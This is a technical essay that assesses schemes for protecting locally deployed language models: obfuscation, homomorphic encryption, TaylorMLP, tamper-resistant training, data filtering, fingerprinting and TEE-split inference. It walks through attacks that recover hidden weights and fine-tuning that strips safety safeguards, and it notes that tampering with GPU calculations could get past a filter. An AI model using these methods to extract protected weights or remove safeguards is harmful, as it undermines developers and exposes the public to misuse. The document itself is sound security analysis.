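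The difficulty appears even in a "model" that answers every prompt with the same secret word. Its OML version gives the word to anyone with a valid token. This amounts to witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone who can solve a stated puzzle can open it. Witness encryption can be built from iO, but the definition in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, guarantees secrecy only when the puzzle has no solution. In OML, every prompt has a valid token that the attacker cannot find, so the guarantee does not apply.

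A more specialised token scheme could probably repair the theorem. Suppose the owner's public verification key has a decoy version that the attacker cannot tell from the real one, but that accepts tokens only for the N prompts the attacker has already paid for. With the decoy, the program gives N real answers and noise for everything else. It therefore computes the same function as a plain table of those N answers, and iO makes the two indistinguishable. An attacker with N tokens would learn nothing about the model beyond the N answers.

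Cryptographers have built signature schemes with decoy keys of this sort for other uses of iO. The argument requires the attacker's N prompts to be fixed in advance and the published file to be padded to at least the size of the table. It also doesn't cover distillation from the N answers. Still, it suggests that iO is much better at enforcing tokens than at protecting a filter. A customer without valid tokens holds a program that might as well contain no model, but a program that gives a customer unlimited filtered answers must contain something very like one.

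### Assumptions and running times

Cheng and colleagues do not recommend building OML this way, and the state of iO explains why. For most of iO's history, nobody knew whether it was possible. That changed in 2021 and 2022, when two papers by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based it on well-studied mathematical problems. A quantum computer could solve one of those problems, as Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in later work.

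Other researchers have tried to build iO from lattice problems so that it would resist attacks by quantum computers. The best known of these problems is learning with errors (LWE), the task of recovering secret numbers from equations whose answers each contain a small random error. But according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), besides LWE, every current lattice-based candidate needs new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

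The better-founded schemes are far too slow to use. They build on functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder learn the value of one function on encrypted data and nothing else. The standard method for turning this into indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) has the user run the encryption procedure inside the decryption procedure, once for every bit of the input. Vitalik Buterin puts the running time above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security parameter, which is 10²⁰ when λ is 100. In a follow-up post, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), he estimates that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

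The most serious attempt to do better comes from Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation that wants obfuscation for private transactions and voting. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the nested encryption with matrix multiplication. The developer encrypts the program and publishes two matrices for each bit of the input, one for a 0 and one for a 1. The user multiplies together the matrices that match their input bits. The product encodes the whole input under a secret that differs for every input, because the user could work out a shared secret by subtracting one encoding from another. The user then runs the encrypted program on the encoded input. A locked decryption key, supplied as part of the encoding, decrypts the result only if the user ran the prescribed program.

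Diamond iO cuts the estimated computation for the step it replaces by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁵. That step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated total running time, so the total is more than 10³³ times as long as the step. If the step took a billionth of a second, the whole evaluation would take more than 10²⁴ seconds on the same machine, which is about two million times the age of the universe. Buterin describes the running time as "planetary", compared with "galactic" for earlier schemes, and thinks a few more optimisations might make some uses feasible. That seems optimistic given the paper's ratio, at least for the version the paper describes.

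Diamond iO's security is also a concern because it depends on LWE, on a stronger assumption called evasive LWE, and on a new assumption of its own, all-product LWE. Researchers published attacks on versions of evasive LWE in 2025. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, Suegami, the team's lead, argued that changes to the design would avoid these attacks.

### From four bits to a language model

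Machina iO has also written code, which provides some of the field's few measurements. Zero Knowledge's podcast newsletter *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit took over six hours and produced a 50-gigabyte file. A program with four bits of input has 16 possible inputs, so if it gives a yes-or-no answer, a complete table of its behaviour fits in two bytes.

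Even that figure makes iO look more practical than it is, because the code did less than the theory requires. Suegami's 2025 slides list the shortcuts. The implementation hid a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, and it handled only linear operations on encrypted data. One of its components could not be proved secure. The team had not implemented the final step that yields iO, and Suegami acknowledges that the chosen parameters might be too optimistic.

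The team set a 2026 target of 64 input bits. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from PSE, the team's parent group at the Ethereum Foundation, scheduled end-to-end obfuscation and evaluation at that size for the third quarter, with a presentation at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. Under another version of the roadmap, a concrete estimate of the hardware and time needed for such a program would also meet the target. That version lists one of the main prerequisites, a way to stop errors from building up as the input gets longer, as designed but not yet implemented.

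There is no public sign that the team met the target. As of August 2026, PSE's latest post on iO was from 22 May and introduced a series on decryption keys for encrypted computation. In late July, Buterin still called Diamond iO infeasible.

Support for 64-bit inputs would be a real advance for cryptography, but 64 bits hold only eight characters of plain text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes about 17,000 bits.

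The program is a bigger obstacle than the prompt. A model with 8 billion weights uses each weight about once per token, so it performs roughly 8 billion multiplications and as many additions. One multiplication and one addition on 16-bit numbers together take over a thousand logic gates, the elementary operations that most obfuscation schemes work with. Each token therefore needs very roughly 10¹³ gates. If an obfuscated program could process a gate in a millionth of a second, each token would take about 116 days. The hospital's target of 20 tokens a second would require processing 200 trillion gates a second.

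Theoretical results on program size look far more encouraging. Jain, Jin and colleagues describe the first iO construction in which the obfuscated program is less than twice as large as the original, for what they call a large class of useful programs. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Twice that is 32 gigabytes, less than Machina iO needed for four bits.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. The size result applies to large programs, for which fixed overhead becomes negligible relative to program size, though that overhead may be enormous. It concerns file length, from which we can infer little about running time. It also assumes that some other iO scheme already exists to build on. The same paper shows how the size of an obfuscated program can depend only on its secret part, leaving the public part as is. This would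 help someone hide a short key inside a long program. In a language model, the architecture and code are short and the weights make up nearly the whole file, so the technique would save little space.

The overhead of iO has also been an obstacle for researchers who need it for other purposes. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed circuits for a signature scheme whose quantum key works only once and whose security depends on iO. With the best theoretical constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the original's, but they found even this too much and implemented the unobfuscated version.

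Buterin hopefully compares iO to succinct proofs, which let someone check a long calculation quickly. They were impractical in 2010 and are now in everyday use on blockchains. He imagines iO improving until an obfuscated program takes a day to run on a powerful graphics processor. That would be fast enough to count votes in an election, but a chatbot that needed a day for each token would take months to write a paragraph.

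Witness encryption, a related tool, may be closer to practical use. *Stanford Professor's Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin More Anonymous* (Torpey, 2026) reported in November on Praxis, a preprint in which David Tse and two colleagues claim to make witness encryption practical on an ordinary laptop. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Even if the claim holds up, witness encryption would not protect a running model. It could keep a file of weights locked until the customer met some condition, but the customer would then have the weights. No one knows how to build iO from ordinary witness encryption, although witness encryption can be built from iO.

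### Computing on encrypted weights

Another approach, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the OML version, the owner encrypts the weights and publishes them with a public key. The customer uses that key to encrypt a prompt, runs the whole model on encrypted numbers, and gets an encrypted answer. Only the owner has the secret key, so the customer sends the answer back with a permission token, and the owner decrypts it.

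This meets several of the requirements for protected local deployment, and cryptographers trust the assumptions it relies on much more than those behind lattice-based iO. The customer never sees the weights, and extra copies of the file are useless without the owner. The owner can end a customer's access by refusing to decrypt for them.

Cheng and colleagues treat proof that the customer produced the encrypted answer by running the model as optional, but a secure version would have to make it compulsory. Without such a proof, a customer could send the owner a batch of encrypted weights, claim that it was an answer, and get the weights back in readable form. The owner would have no way to know before decrypting it. Producing the proof would require more computation from the customer.

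FHE already requires 10³ to 10⁵ times the ordinary computation, according to Cheng and colleagues. At that rate, a token that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take between 20 seconds and 33 minutes, and a 500-token answer would take between 2.8 hours and 11.6 days. The most exact forms of FHE also work only on whole numbers, so the owner has to round the weights, which can make the model worse. Cheng and colleagues judge FHE infeasible for full-scale language models.

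The overhead may well fall, since the range reflects software and hardware from 2025 or earlier. A hundredfold improvement would cut the best case to 0.2 seconds per token, which is slow but usable, and the worst case to 20 seconds.

Even if FHE were fast, the developer would still read every answer. A hospital that wanted to keep patients' records on its own premises would have to send each discharge summary to the developer for decryption. It would also need a network connection and at least a thousand times as much computing as the developer would use to run the model. On those terms, a closed API is better for both sides. People more commonly use FHE to protect the prompt. The customer encrypts it, the developer runs the model on it without being able to read it, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. This protects the customer's privacy well, but the model stays on the developer's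 servers.

In principle, iO could remove the need for the owner to decrypt results. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) proposes obfuscating one small program that contains a decryption key and using it for every application. The program would check a proof that an encrypted calculation had been done correctly, and decrypt the result only if the proof was valid. The proposal is meant for private transactions on Ethereum, but the same design could serve a language model. The customer would run the encrypted model, prove that they had run it correctly, and use the small program to decrypt the answer on their own machine.

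This avoids having to obfuscate the 10¹³ gates, because the obfuscated part would stay the same size however large the model was. The customer would still bear the full computational overhead of FHE and of the proof. Suegami and Bottazzi list practical proofs for FHE and a way to check proofs inside the obfuscated program among the pieces still missing. Since no one would be counting queries, the customer could copy the package and distil the model as freely as with the sealed file.

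### Obfuscation with a small chip

*HardCODE* (Saha, Sinha and colleagues, October 2025) achieves iO with low overhead by using hardware as well as software. The developer stores a fixed-size secret key in a simple tamper-proof chip, and the obfuscated circuit works only together with that chip. The security proof assumes that nobody can extract the key. It also relies on assumptions from the design of block ciphers, which encrypt data through repeated rounds of substitution and rearrangement. Cryptographers have studied these assumptions for decades, but the assumptions remain heuristic.

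Saha and colleagues built a version of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from a lightweight cipher called PRESENT and a commercial hardware security module, a device that banks and other businesses use to guard cryptographic keys. They report very small overheads and describe the result as the first practical demonstration of iO. They obfuscated C-17, the smallest circuit in a standard test set from 1985. It has five inputs, two outputs and six gates.

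In theory the method works for circuits of any reasonable size, but a demonstration on six gates is little evidence that it would work for a model that needs 10¹³ gates for every token. The chip makes a copied file useless to anyone without a chip that holds the right key, which software alone cannot do. The method still guarantees only iO, so a built-in filter is no safer than before. A developer willing to trust a tamper-proof chip in the customer's building could also consider running some or all of the model inside protected hardware, and that part would not need obfuscation.

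## Releasing altered weights without special hardware

Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for a language model, so machine learning researchers have looked for faster methods. These methods alter the model's weights before release, and the altered model runs on an ordinary computer.

Weight-release schemes such as TaylorMLP aim to meet the second requirement by publishing altered weights that are supposed to run the model without revealing the originals. Tamper-resistant training and data filtering leave the weights readable and aim to meet the fourth requirement by making the model hard to adapt for harmful uses. Fingerprinting, as in OML 1.0, relates to the third and sixth requirements. It helps the developer catch companies that copy or run the model without permission, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing so.

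### TaylorMLP

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes TaylorMLP, which was designed as a kind of trial version. A hospital could test a model on its own records without sending them anywhere, then apply to the developer for the original weights. The trial version has to be as accurate as the original but too slow for large-scale use.

The scheme alters a component called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which appears in every layer of a language model. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix V to get a list of numbers z, adds a second list b, and passes each entry through a fixed curve called the activation function. It then multiplies the result by another matrix W and adds a list c. The i-th output is

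y_i = ⟨W_i, Act(z + b)⟩ + c_i

where W_i is the i-th row of W, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

A Taylor series approximates a curve near a chosen point from its height there, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. TaylorMLP expands the activation function around a point z₀, midway between the largest and smallest values of z that the developer observed on a large body of text. It then folds W into the terms of the series:

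Θ_{i,n} = W_i ⊙ Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the activation function, and the n = 0 term also absorbs c_i. The developer publishes V, z₀ and the coefficients Θ up to some order N, but leaves out W, b and c. The recipient calculates

y_i ≈ Σ ⟨Θ_{i,n}, (z − z₀)ⁿ⟩, summed from n = 0 to N.

More terms make the answer more accurate but take longer to compute. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.440 on four question-answering tests in its original form and 0.207 with N = 0. With N = 4 it scored 0.440 again, but the time per token rose from 0.031 to 0.134 seconds. Mistral-7B needed N = 8 to match its original accuracy, which made it 8.7 times slower.

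The slowdown conflicts with the first requirement. The hospital service described earlier needs a token every 0.05 seconds. On the researchers' equipment, the original Llama-3-8B met that speed but the protected version did not. The slowdown is also a weak barrier to misuse, since someone with a large enough budget can run more machines. An approved customer receives the original weights, so from then on the developer depends on a contract.

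Wang and colleagues claimed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the weights from the coefficients, but the attacker they simulated to test this never used the coefficients. Instead, they replaced the protected weights with random numbers and tried to relearn them, either from benchmark questions or from the original model's outputs. Both attempts failed badly. Mistral-7B, for example, averaged 0.078 after retraining, compared with 0.461 for the original. These results show only that relearning a billion weights from limited data is hard.

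They also argued that LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model, would not work without the original weights. This claim has a similar weakness, because TaylorMLP hides only 1.31 billion of Llama-3-8B's roughly 8 billion weights and leaves the rest readable and trainable.

### Why the coefficients determine the weights

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, showed that anyone with the coefficients can calculate the weights. Take a single hidden weight w, and let s be the matching entry of z₀ + b. TaylorMLP works entry by entry, so each coefficient for that weight is

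θ_n = w × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(s) / n!

There are only two unknowns, w and s, and each value of n supplies another equation. Dividing one equation by another cancels w:

(1! × θ₁) / (2! × θ₂) = Act′(s) / Act″(s)

The left side comes from the published file. The right side depends only on s, because the activation function is public. A standard numerical method can solve for s. Putting s into the formula for θ₁ gives w, and subtracting z₀ from s gives b.

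This is easier to see with a simpler activation function, Act(x) = x², whose first derivative is 2x and second derivative is 2. If the file contains θ₁ = 30 and θ₂ = 5, the left side is 30 / 10 = 3 and the right side is 2s / 2 = s, so s = 3. Since θ₁ = w × 2s, the hidden weight w is 30 / 6 = 5.

With real activation functions the ratio can be numerically unstable, but the attacker has many more equations than unknowns. The same s applies to a whole column of W. In Llama-3-8B with N = 4, that column has 4,096 weights and the file contains 16,384 coefficients for it, not counting the n = 0 terms, so the attacker has 16,384 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Raising N to slow recipients down also gives the attacker more equations.

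Yang and colleagues tested the method on six models, from OPT-125M to Llama2-13B. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of its true value. The smallest model took 20 seconds and the largest under ten minutes, on a 20-core machine without a graphics processor. They estimated that renting a similar machine would cost at most $0.22 per model.

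### What a secure scheme would have to guarantee

Wang and colleagues never defined what an attacker should be unable to do, and Yang and colleagues blame this for the flaw going unnoticed. They describe a weight-release scheme as five procedures: training the model, running it, generating any keys, converting the weights W into a released version W′, and running W′. The scheme is correct if W′ gives the same answers as W, within a small tolerance. They then define security through three games:

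- **Weight recovery:** the attacker receives W′ and any public key, and wins by producing weights close enough to W.
- **Efficient inference:** the attacker also receives a random input, and wins by matching the released model's answer with less computation than W′ needs.
- **Indistinguishability:** the attacker receives two different models trained on the same data and the released version of one of them, and wins by identifying which one it came from.

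A scheme is secure in the first two games if every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning, and in the third if no such attacker can do noticeably better than a coin toss.

Preventing weight recovery is a weak requirement, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because an attacker might build a different set of equally good weights. The efficient-inference game suits schemes that rely on slowness. Anyone who recovers the weights can run the original model at full speed, so a scheme that fails the recovery game should also fail this one. The proof assumes that recovering the weights and running them once takes less time than a single run of the slow version. That is unrealistic if recovery takes ten minutes and the answer is short, but the attacker can reuse the weights after recovering them once.

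The indistinguishability game has the opposite problem, because it seems too strict for any working scheme to pass. The attacker can give the same prompt to W′ and both originals and see which original W′ agrees with. This works because two separately trained models will usually differ on some prompt, and correctness requires W′ to answer as its original does. Indistinguishability obfuscation avoids this problem by comparing only programs that give identical answers.

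A useful definition would have to be stricter than one that only rules out weight recovery, but looser than this. Meeting it with software alone would amount to obfuscating the model, which would bring back the problems described in the previous section. Yang and colleagues recommend that designers state their security goals, prove them from accepted assumptions and invite attacks before release, while the developer can still switch to a better scheme.

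### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A developer can also publish readable weights and try to make them hard to misuse. In 2024 the best-known attempt was TAR, which trains the model against simulated tampering so that its safeguards survive. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Earlier safeguards had failed after a few steps. The paper also reported that TAR preserved the model's harmless abilities.

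Results from outside testers were less encouraging. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that leading methods, including some designed to resist tampering, have repeatedly failed within dozens of training steps. The best result they know of from second-party testing is resistance to several hundred steps. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but these figures are hard to compare with step counts because one step can use dozens of examples.

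Casper and colleagues draw partly on a 2024 re-evaluation by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They cite it as evidence that a defence can withstand some kinds of tampering and fail against others, that the outcome can depend on the exact training settings, and that methods which hold up longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences already built in. For each pairing of model and tampering method, it usually tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

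A tampered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models answered harmful requests but had lost most of their ability. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been of little practical use.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Of the defenses, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since convincing answers get higher harmfulness scores, part of TAR's apparent protection may come from the model being less capable.

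Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. None withstood the full set of tests while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two defences against a much weaker attack of 64 training steps, with only 2% of the training data harmful. One, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, both defences left every model tested with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or above.

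These methods may still help customers who fine-tune in good faith. A defence called CRL reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made almost no difference when someone was trying to remove the safeguards. Most of the tests used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but preliminary tests on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone does not seem to help.

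### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filtering the training data holds up better than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), one of the main studies of filtering, as evidence that filtered models can resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning. This is the strongest result for any method that leaves the weights readable.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. The developer has to filter the data before training, so a company that already has a capable model would need to train a new one.

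The results of filtering vary with the subject and the implementation. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. One implementation was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking computer systems and defending them.

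A filtered model can also use information it did not learn in training. *Deep Ignorance* found that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a source containing the answer. Many models can now search the web, so they may be able to find information that was filtered from their training data. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested whether a large model that knows nothing about a field is worse at finding and using such material, as human non-experts are.

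Thousands of fine-tuning steps may also be less of an obstacle than they sound. Casper and colleagues estimate that this much fine-tuning might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be harder, but they say it is unclear how much of a barrier that would be.

Filtering produces a model that resembles the hypothetical M′ from the discussion of iO, which matched the original on every permitted prompt but had no knowledge of weapons. A developer who could build M′ would have much less reason to obfuscate it for safety. They might still want to protect their investment, which filtering does not do.

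### Fingerprints and penalties

The ideal version of OML would give useful answers only with a permission token. OML 1.0 answers everyone and relies on catching people who use it without permission. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security" and consider OML 1.0 ready to deploy.

Before releasing the model, the developer fine-tunes it to give particular responses to secret prompts, known as keys. Each key and its response form a fingerprint. A company that wants to offer the model to the public signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to obtain a token from a central platform for every query. Testers pose as ordinary users and send the company some of the keys. If the expected response comes back and the platform has no record of a token for that query, the company has broken the licence and loses money from its deposit.

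Suppose the company skips the token for a share α of its queries, and the testers send n keys. Each key has a probability of 1 − α of arriving when the company is following the rules. If the tests are independent, the probability of catching the company at least once is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A company that skips 1% of its tokens has a 63% chance of being caught after 100 tests and a 99.996% chance after 1,000. If it skips only 0.1%, 1,000 tests bring the chance to 63%. (An appendix to the paper uses α for the share of queries with permission, and mislabels the chance of detection as the chance of evasion.)

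The developer needs many fingerprints because checking one reveals it to the company, which can then remove it. In experiments on Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, Cheng and colleagues embedded 1,024 fingerprints while keeping performance close to the original model's. Keys made of random tokens did less damage to the model, but a company could easily screen them out. Keys that read like natural language were harder to spot but reduced performance more, so the researchers averaged the fingerprinted weights with the originals to limit the loss.

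Ordinary fine-tuning removed some of the fingerprints. After three passes through 50,000 instructions, 712 of the 1,024 still worked. Starting with more fingerprints brought diminishing returns, since only 1,171 of 8,192 survived. 712 tests would still have a 99.9% chance of catching the company that skips 1% of its tokens. But this fine-tuning was not meant to erase the fingerprints, so the figures do not show how many would survive a deliberate attempt to erase them.

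The fingerprints also worked less reliably with standing instructions, which companies often add to every prompt. Only 62% worked with them on the basic version of Mistral-7B, and 47% on the version trained to follow instructions. Training the fingerprints alongside sample instructions raised both figures to about 98%. This lowered the basic version's average score on other tasks from 0.55 to 0.46 but did not change the other version's score.

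Companies could also cooperate. If each copy of the model has different fingerprints, companies that compare answers can notice when one copy responds oddly and withhold that answer. Cheng and colleagues propose sharing each fingerprint among several copies in a pattern that identifies the members of the group. For N copies and a group of up to K companies, they prove that a number of fingerprints proportional to

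(K² log N + K⁴ log K) × log(1/δ)

is enough to identify them with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper does not give the constant of proportionality. If it is 1, identifying three companies among 1,000 with 99% probability takes about 700 fingerprints, within what Mistral-7B could hold. For ten companies, the group size that the paper suggests planning for, the figure is about 109,000. A better pattern might need fewer, but the proof does not provide one.

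Fingerprinting works best for enforcing licences against established businesses that offer a model to the public and have a deposit to lose. It does little to stop an anonymous user who wants help with a weapon, because any penalty would come after the model had answered. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that preventing harmful outputs requires a check before the model answers.

It also works poorly for private deployments. If a hospital runs the model only for its own staff, testers have no public service to query, and the hospital would have to send every prompt to the platform to obtain tokens.

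## Splitting a model between an ordinary GPU and a secure chip

TaylorMLP failed because its published file contained everything needed to undo the disguise. A secure chip can keep some of that information hidden. Many phones, laptops and servers already have a shielded area of the processor called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Running the whole model there would be simplest, but on most devices the TEE is too small, too slow or both.

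Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, give 16 to 64 megabytes of protected memory for Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones, and about 128 megabytes for the first version of Intel's SGX. A single matrix from one layer of Llama-3-8B takes up 224 megabytes in the number format these schemes use. Server processors can have gigabytes of protected memory, but they lack a GPU's speed. On an SGX server, multiplying by that one matrix took over 70 milliseconds, which comes to more than two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers. For Llama-3.1-405B, the time approached one second per layer. (The paper converts this to 32 seconds per token, but that model has 126 layers, so two minutes is nearer the mark.)

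Some recent Nvidia server GPUs have their own TEEs, but much of the hardware now in use does not. Designers who want to use ordinary GPUs therefore split the work. The GPU does the matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a language model's arithmetic, while the secure chip holds the secret data and performs the lighter steps between multiplications.

*Slalom* (2018), by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, split the work between SGX and a GPU. Compared with running everything inside SGX, this processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs in the same time when the secure part only checked the GPU's answers, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the user's data. Slalom did not hide the weights from the GPU, but later designers adapted the arrangement to do so.

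### One layer, step by step

Suppose a layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W. Let x be (1, 2) and let the columns of W be (2, 4) and (1, 3). The correct output is 1×2 + 2×4 = 10 and 1×1 + 2×3 = 7. A split scheme could reach it as follows:

1. Before delivery, the developer multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The customer's file contains the columns (5, 15) and (6, 12). Only the secure part knows the scales and the original order.
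2. When the model runs, the secure part adds a random mask, say (3, 1), to the input and gives the GPU (4, 3).
3. The GPU multiplies and returns 4×5 + 3×15 = 65 and 4×6 + 3×12 = 60.
4. The secure part subtracts the mask's contribution, which is 3×5 + 1×15 = 30 and 3×6 + 1×12 = 30. That leaves 35 and 30. It swaps them back and divides by 3 and 5 to get 10 and 7.

Some designs need the mask because the owner can watch everything that passes between the two parts. In TransLinkGuard (2024), for example, the secure part also reorders some of the inputs. An owner who saw the same numbers before and after the reordering could work out the secret order.

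Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, state the general requirements. If O disguises the weights and R restores the answer, then

R(X × O(W)) = XW, and cost(O) + cost(R) ≪ cost(XW),

where ≪ means "is far less than". The second condition causes most of the trouble. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide W well, but the secure part would then have to calculate the effect of all those numbers, which takes as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. Step 4 has the same problem. Working out the mask's contribution took four multiplications, exactly as many as the GPU did.

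### Disguises that left the directions visible

*NNSplitter* (2023) changed only 275 of a network's more than 11 million weights and kept the original values in the TEE. Anyone who copied the weights stored outside the TEE got a network that performed badly.

Zhou and colleagues later applied this kind of disguise to BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, after training it to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The disguised model scored 49%, no better than chance, but the copy they rebuilt from it scored 93.2%, the same as an attacker achieved with the real weights.

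Other designers scaled or shuffled whole columns, as in the worked example. *Game of Arrows* (2025) showed that these disguises don't hide a column's direction, because scaling changes only its length and shuffling changes only its position. In the example, the second number in the column (2, 4) is twice the first, and the same is true of (6, 12) in the customer's file.

The direction matters because these schemes usually protect a model that the developer made by fine-tuning a public one, and fine-tuning tends to change directions only slightly. If the corresponding column in the public model is (2.1, 3.9), then (6, 12) is a better match than (5, 15). *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, ArrowMatch, that uses such similarities to undo the shuffling and then estimates the columns' lengths with the help of the protected model's answers.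 The paper reports that the attack exposed this weakness in five widely adopted defences.

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a replacement called ArrowCloak. It turns each column w_i into

p_i × w_i + q_i × v

and then shuffles the results. The scale p_i and the amount q_i differ from column to column, but the mask v is the same for every column in the matrix. Adding v changes each column's direction, so the columns no longer resemble those of the public model. The secure part can undo this cheaply because it has to multiply the input by only one extra column. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did little better than an attacker who had never seen the disguised weights.

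### Masks prepared in advance

The next successful attack, in February 2026, targeted the mask on the input. Saini and colleagues measured how slowly a model runs when the secure part has to calculate the effect of a fresh mask each time. With a 128-token prompt, a protected Llama-3-8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token.

A shortcut reduced this to 3.61 seconds, which still misses the one-second target for the hospital service described earlier. The secure part prepares a small set of masks in advance, usually ten in these tests, and stores the effect of each. For every new input, it mixes the masks in random proportions and can mix their stored effects in the same proportions. This takes about 0.7 megabytes per layer instead of 224.

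This method is flawed because the resulting masks are much less random than they look. Suppose the secure part in the worked example had prepared only the mask (3, 1), and so could add only multiples of (3, 1). Subtracting three times the second number from the first would then cancel the mask, whatever the multiple. The masked input (4, 3) gives 4 − 9 = −5, and so does the true input (1, 2), since 1 − 6 = −5. With ten prepared masks and inputs of 14,336 numbers, as in Llama-3-8B, similar calculations reveal almost all of the input.

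Saini and colleagues simulated a system like TransLinkGuard with this shortcut and recovered its secret ordering exactly. One layer of Llama-3-8B took about 6.2 minutes, so the whole model should take a little over three hours. A layer of Llama-3-70B took 25 minutes and a layer of Llama-3.1-405B about 101 minutes, so the largest model would take around nine days with their single-threaded program. The rebuilt Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

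Neither preparing more masks nor mixing a random subset of them each time stopped the attack, though preparing more masks made it take proportionally longer. The attack needs no public model for comparison, but it assumes that the machine's owner can feed chosen values to the secure part. It also assumes the shortcut, which some published systems use explicitly. Saini and colleagues argue that running a large language model with the others would be impractical without it.

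The shortcut also undermines a check on the GPU's calculations. Two systems, Soter and TSQP, mix test inputs with known answers into the real work so that the secure chip can detect tampering by the owner. Both build their tests from a small prepared set. Saini and colleagues showed that an owner could tell the tests from the real inputs, answer them correctly and alter everything else. For a developer who relies on the model's safeguards, this may be as serious as losing the weights, since altered calculations could help someone get past a filter.

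### How ArrowCloak failed

The mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security relied on learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind several of the obfuscation schemes described earlier. Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as LWE is to solve, a designer has to prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. *Game of Arrows* instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equations so that they resembled LWE.

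The resemblance was also imperfect. LWE needs errors independent of the other numbers in the equations. ArrowCloak used the difference between the public and fine-tuned weights as its errors, but the fine-tuned weights also appear elsewhere in the equations. Rounding the numbers to integers, as the argument required, also introduced a scaling factor on one side that did not cancel. The preprint *MOSAIC* had criticised the LWE argument a few weeks earlier but offered no practical attack.

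A scheme can be secure even if its proof is wrong, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a practical weakness and found one in the shared mask. If each column of a matrix were an arrow in a room, ArrowCloak would push every arrow along the same north–south line, each by a different amount, and leave its east–west and vertical positions unchanged. In BERT, the columns of most matrices have 768 dimensions, so an attacker can ignore the masked direction and still compare the columns with those of the public model in the other 767.

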